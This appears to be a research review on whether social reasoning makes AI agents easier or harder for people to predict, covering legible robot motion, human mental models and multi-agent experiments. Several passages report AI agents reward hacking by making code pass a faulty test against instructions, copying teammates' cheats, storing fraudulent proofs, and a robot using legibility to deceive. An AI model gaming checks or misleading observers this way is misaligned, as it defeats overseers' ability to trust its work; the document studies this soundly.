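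Robots can also use legible actions to show what they believe. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that infers its user's goal and shows the user what it has inferred by favouring actions that are much more probable under that goal than under any other. In the table, swinging left is 14 times as probable when the goal is the left cup as when it is the right cup.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, restricted how far a robot could depart from the motion people expected. Exaggerated motion within that limit made the robot's intention clearer to novices, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew the intention. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot with an obvious goal can also be hard to predict if it jitters or suddenly changes its plan.

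Both properties seem useful in practice. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, found that they improved performance when people and a robot worked together on a physical task, and increased people's trust and comfort. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies legibility to whole plans and describes a study in which people preferred legible plans to predictable ones.

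To act legibly, an agent needs some model of what its observer will infer, even if a designer supplied it. But the same model can help the agent mislead. A robot that wants the cup on the right can swing left and leave the observer 93% sure of the wrong goal. Dragan extended the mathematics of legibility to deception. An agent's ability to model observers therefore makes it easier to read only if it also has a reason to be understood.

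### Why social reasoning might make agents easier to predict

People already explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and goals, and they can predict artificial agents the same way if those agents act on beliefs and goals, including beliefs about each other. Someone who knows that a kitchen agent tracks what its partner has seen can expect it to fetch the plate when a wall hides the pot from the partner. Agents that model the people watching them can also choose actions that make their purpose clear.

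There is good evidence that people explain behaviour by attributing mental states, even to objects they know are inanimate. Gurney and colleagues describe an experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed people geometric shapes moving in and out of a rectangle, and the viewers interpreted the movements as social behaviour. People will therefore explain an agent's behaviour in this way whether or not it reasons socially, but the explanations will produce good predictions only if they fit the agent.

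In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose mental model completely matched an algorithm predicted it correctly 97.5% of the time, but only 11% of the 1,250 participants had a high or complete match. That share was 61% for algorithms that applied a single familiar concept much as a person would, and less than 1% for the others. People could use the right model once they had it, but had trouble finding it. "It wants to deliver soup but does not know the pot is full" is a familiar idea, so an agent that really works this way should be among the easier ones to predict. This is an inference, because the study did not test agents that model partners. About 8% of participants predicted correctly at least 80% of the time even though their mental model had little or nothing in common with the algorithm.

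Everyday psychology only partly predicts how language models behave. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared models with people in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. Like people, the models changed strategy in response to results and cooperated more when they might meet the same player again, but they applied these habits more rigidly and responded less to changes in the game. A person who expected a humanlike opponent would have anticipated these habits but misjudged when the model would abandon them. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more flexible.

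People can also overestimate how deeply a model reasons. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a number-guessing game in which a player who reasons without limit guesses zero. They chose zero more often against language models than against other people. Of 11 participants who chose zero against the models, six mentioned the models' ability to reason to that answer, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. In a similar game, a Qwen model always guessed 44.44, so a forecast of zero would have been far off.

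Prompting a model to reason socially can make its behaviour easier to describe mathematically. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) looked for the mathematical rule that best fitted each model's play. With ordinary prompts, the best rule for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 was simple reinforcement learning, but simulations using it generally failed to reproduce the models' behaviour. With a prompt to reason socially, the best rules had a player forecast its partner's moves, and simulations using these mostly did reproduce the behaviour. This supports the argument for prompted reasoning, though a researcher with fitted equations can predict a model more easily than an ordinary user can. Copies of a model with the same prompt also varied very little, so observing one copy should reveal a lot about how another would act in the same situation.

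### People and agents in the same kitchen

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether an agent's social reasoning helps the person working with it. They had 68 people play a version of Overcooked, making burgers with each of two agents based on GPT-4o mini. One agent had an extra module that regularly prompted the model to look for patterns in the person's behaviour and suggest how the agent should adjust. Each person played three games with each agent, without knowing which had the module. The researchers also varied who could send messages. The table gives the average of each team's best score.

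| Who could send messages | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module had no significant effect on scores. People agreed more strongly that the agent with the module understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation, and slightly more strongly that they understood that agent. When Zhang and colleagues later asked them to compare the agents, most had noticed a difference, but they could not accurately identify which agent understood them better. These results are compatible because the difference in ratings was small. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random rating of the agent with the module would be higher than a random rating of the agent without it only about 59% of the time.

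Some participants therefore credited the wrong agent with the better understanding. They tended to judge by how well an agent's work complemented their own. An agent that always cooks beef would seem to understand a person who likes chopping lettuce, even if it did not model what that person wanted.

The experiment is weaker evidence about prediction than about impressions, because it did not ask participants to forecast the agent's next move. The module mostly looked for habits and preferences, so it did not need to track false beliefs. The other agent also received the game history and reflected on how to coordinate with the person, which may have narrowed the difference between the two agents. The task also may not have required a detailed model of the partner. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, 2026) describes the same problem in ASIST,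 a United States defence research programme that built AI coaches for search-and-rescue teams. People could do the programme's tasks very well without much social interaction, so the coaches' theory of mind had little to contribute.

Participants in the burger kitchen worked out what an agent was doing mainly from its actions. They said messages were hard to attend to, and most of those who could send them rarely did. Some participants looked for regular sequences, such as whether the agent always did one task right after another, while others looked for a division of labour. Looking for sequences stops working when an agent adapts to a new partner and breaks the sequence, but looking for a division of labour can still work if the agent keeps trying to do whatever its partner is not doing.

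People may credit machines with more understanding as the machines get better at social conversation. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop, in which outputs that look like theory of mind lead people to treat an AI as humanlike, which makes them attribute more understanding to it. Users' own characteristics may also affect how much mind they attribute to an AI. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), language models played users with assigned characteristics, and nine of the 13 increased how much mind these users attributed to an assistant. Real people may not respond as simulated users do, but if they do, two people could expect different behaviour from the same agent because of their own characteristics.

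Attributing knowledge to a machine can still be useful. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) suggests that when an AI makes a mistake, effective users ask what information it lacked. It also notes that early studies found, though not consistently, that users benefit from an accurate mental model of an AI.

### Why it might make them harder to predict

When an agent acts on what it has inferred about its partner, an observer who cannot see that inference is missing one cause of the action. Testing the agent alone leaves out that cause, so the results may not apply when it interacts with other agents.

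In Affonso's cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, while Claude Opus 4.6 usually did whatever its partner had just done. An observer can predict GPT-5 Nano well without knowing anything about its partner, but needs to have seen the partner's last move to predict Claude. An agent that responds to its partner can therefore still be predictable, but people need more information to predict it.

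Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, compared agents alone and in groups on a much larger scale. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. A cheating agent made its code pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

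When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. By Foster and Young's measure, using the solo rate of 7% as the forecast for agents that saw an accepted cheat would give an error of 0.76, about four times the error from guessing 50%.

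Vaid planted cheats in the record to test whether teammates influenced each other, since they might have cheated together only because some problems tempted every agent. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for the much older GPT-4.1.

Luna's starting cheating rate of 44% was far above its solo rate of 7%, apparently because one sentence in the team instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents read this sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. When team members had an empty record and no such sentence, only 4 out of 68 did. Being in a team was evidently not enough to cause cheating, which depended instead on what the agents read about acceptance and about other agents' work.

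Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Tested alone, both Claude and Luna would have seemed to follow the rule nearly always, and how much they differ became clear only when they were tested alongside other agents. The difference may not hold for other versions or tasks. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found the reverse, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

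The outcome for a whole group was harder to predict. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 Luna agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Someone who had watched the first set of networks would have forecast the second poorly, even knowing the model, network size and number of planted cheaters.

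### Influence without a model of another mind

Vaid's experiments are strong evidence that agents' behaviour depends on what other agents have done, but they do not show that the agents reasoned about other minds. Neither of Vaid's two explanations requires such reasoning. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply give the agent an example of code that works.

Several results fit these simpler explanations. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing the code to an accepted teammate made no difference. In another experiment, all 84 agents cheated when an accepted cheat appeared as a teammate's work, and 72 out of 84 did when it appeared as the agent's own earlier attempt. The teammate increased cheating there, but most agents cheated without one. Labels also mattered, since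 copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Vaid also looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, for signs that it represented cheating as permitted. On a scale where 0 matched working alone and 1 matched being told that cheating was allowed, the model averaged 0.49 when it saw a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without the label. The confidence intervals overlap, and the scale did not measure how the model represented the teammate's beliefs or intentions.

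An experimenter could test for social reasoning by keeping the code and its label the same and changing only what the teammate knew. In one version, the record would show that the teammate had read the rule against cheating, and in the other that it had not. An agent that considers its teammate's knowledge could treat the first cheat as a deliberate violation and the second as a mistake. If agents copied both equally often, the record would probably be influencing them in some simpler way.

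Influence of this kind also occurs outside controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents with a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Agents that searched it for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds a caution about another case, in which agents shared exploits on a message board. Those agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually open to influence. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat.

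Vaid's agents often wrote that they were copying a cheat because the record showed it as accepted. Vaid considers the experiments with labels better evidence, since what an agent writes while working can omit the real cause of its actions. Monitoring systems typically review an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, but the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

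### Social reasoning that is always on or waits for a cue

Designers can affect how predictable an agent is by deciding when it reasons about its partner. An always-on agent reasons about its partner before every action, while a cued agent does so only after a stated signal, such as a question from its user.

Suppose a kitchen agent makes 1,000 decisions, and its partner's beliefs matter in 200 of them. The cue appears in 140 of those 200 and in 40 of the other 800, so the cued agent reasons about its partner 180 times. In the other 820 decisions, a person can predict the agent from tests that left out the partner's beliefs, as long as the agent does not consider them without the cue. But in 60 of those 820 decisions, the partner's beliefs matter and the agent ignores them. For instance, the agent may do nothing when the pot is full and its partner can't see it, because nobody asks.

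The always-on agent has a chance to help in all 200 cases, but a person can never rule out that its action depended on a guess about its partner. In the other 800 cases, guessing uses computation without any benefit and could do harm, such as when the agent mistakes a random movement for an intentional one. Someone who can see what the partner sees can still predict an always-on agent fairly easily, because they know to consider the partner's view every time. People are more likely to be able to see this in a shared kitchen than in a market where agents exchange private messages.

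Gurney proposes letting the situation trigger social reasoning. In this model, which covers conflicts between two agents, an agent starts to reason about the other's mind when

*λ*₁ × *IA* + *λ*₂ × (1 − *AT*) + *λ*₃ × |*RS* − 1| > *θ*

*IA* measures how much the two agents' information differs, and *AT* measures how well the agent can solve the problem by analysis alone. Both range from 0 to 1. *RS* is the agent's sophistication divided by its estimate of its opponent's. The *λ*s are weights and *θ* is a threshold.

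Suppose all the weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.8. If a wall hides important information, *IA* might be 0.9. With *AT* and *RS* both at 1, the total is then 0.9, which is above the threshold, so the agent reasons about its opponent. Without the wall, *IA* is 0, but the total is still 0.9 if the agent can only half solve the problem (*AT* = 0.5) and considers itself 1.4 times as sophisticated as its opponent. A person can see whether there is a wall but not the agent's estimates, so they can see only part of what triggers the reasoning.

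Those estimates can also be wrong. An agent that wrongly thinks it can solve the problem by analysis may not consider its opponent when it should, and one that overlooks a simple solution may consider its opponent unnecessarily. Gurney's model also lets an agent reject the conclusions of its social reasoning, which may look to an observer as if it never reasoned socially. Gurney mentions a stricter version that multiplies by *IA*, so that an agent never reasons about its opponent when both have the same information. That would give people one firm rule to rely on. Gurney has not yet tested either version, even in simulation.

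A stated cue helps people predict an agent only if it is what actually triggers the agent's social reasoning. The sentence about acceptance in Vaid's team instructions described how the record worked, but it had a large effect on how often agents cheated. A designer who publishes a list of cues may similarly not know what else triggers an agent's social reasoning. A model that reasons about its partner spontaneously may also do so when the stated cue is absent.

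Gurney lists the withholding of social reasoning from human partners as an ethical question for future work. Withholding it is riskier if people tend to credit machines with understanding, as some of Zhang and colleagues' participants did. A user who assumes that an assistant would notice a misunderstanding may take its silence to mean there was none, when in fact nothing had cued it to check.

A designer could try to avoid this by limiting what an agent may do with its inferences. For example, a kitchen agent could always track what its partner has seen, but use this only to tell the partner about facts it has missed, such as that the pot is full. The agent would choose its own tasks without considering the partner's beliefs, so people could predict those choices from simpler tests. The partner would still get the information, but the soup might arrive later than if the agent had fetched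 the plate itself.
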